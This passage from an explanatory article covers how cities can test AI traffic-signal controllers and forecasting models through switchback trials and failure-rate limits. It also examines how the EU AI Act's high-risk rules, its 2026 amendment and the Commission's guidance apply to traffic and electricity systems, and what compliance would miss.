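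Even with these limits, the study is better evidence than any simulation of a citywide effect, because real drivers responded on real roads. It shows that coordinated advice to a small share of trips can speed up traffic for others, but not whether live advice to most drivers would cause the oscillations that the delay models predict.

### After full deployment

Once the new controller runs everywhere all the time, a city has nothing to compare it with. If traffic improves, the cause could be the controller or a large employer moving away. The city can keep a comparison by returning to the earlier controller on randomly chosen days, perhaps one in ten. This gives up about a tenth of the benefit, but it shows whether the benefit lasts as conditions change. It also adds the variation to the logged data that is needed to evaluate the next controller by reweighting.

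A trial of ordinary length provides little information about rare disasters. If a controller runs for 182 days without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still 1.6% a day, or about six days a year, assuming the days are independent. Engineers have to rely on simulated failures and a tested fallback for storms and blackouts.

### What EU law requires

Most developers have no obligation to run such trials. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal standard for these systems, through its rules for AI it classes as high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

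Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup plans are one accepted way to achieve this. Systems that continue to learn in use must also limit the risk of feedback loops, which the Act describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".

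None of this applies yet to the systems in Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original. The delay is part of an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and left Article 15 unchanged.

The amendment changed the definition of a safety component. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The new articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

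Where that leaves a particular forecasting model is uncertain. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples:

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | A platform that analyses traffic flow but doesn't directly trigger changes |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasts of energy demand; supervised forecasts of grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals |

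The Commission concedes that a faulty imbalance forecast could mislead the market and affect grid stability, but it still leaves such forecasts out because it sees no direct link to the potential harm. This distinction seems weak for a forecast that operators routinely follow, and it fits poorly with the rule that brings back systems whose failure would endanger people. The accompanying guidance, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), is provisional. It appeared in May, before the amendment became law, and states that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

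### What compliance would not detect

The clause on feedback loops covers systems that keep learning after release. A model with fixed parameters can still send every driver to the same road, or steer a queue into a range that the model's training data never covered. The broader duty of resilience might apply to such cases, but it includes no method for finding them. It is also unclear whether a model that engineers refit once a year "continues to learn".

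The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but it doesn't specify which metrics. A provider could choose mean absolute error and average coverage, and the forecasts in Xuancheng would have done respectably on both. Article 15 doesn't require a comparison with a simpler controller, an oracle test or a switchback. Providers of the infrastructure systems in Annex III normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so there may be no outside reviewer to notice if they overlook interference or tune and test on the same simulator.

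Much of the harm is also outside the Act's scope. A signal controller can be accurate, well documented and supervised by people, have a working fallback, and keep every junction safe, but still make thousands of people a few minutes late each day. To find out whether this is happening, a city has to compare the controller with the one it replaced.
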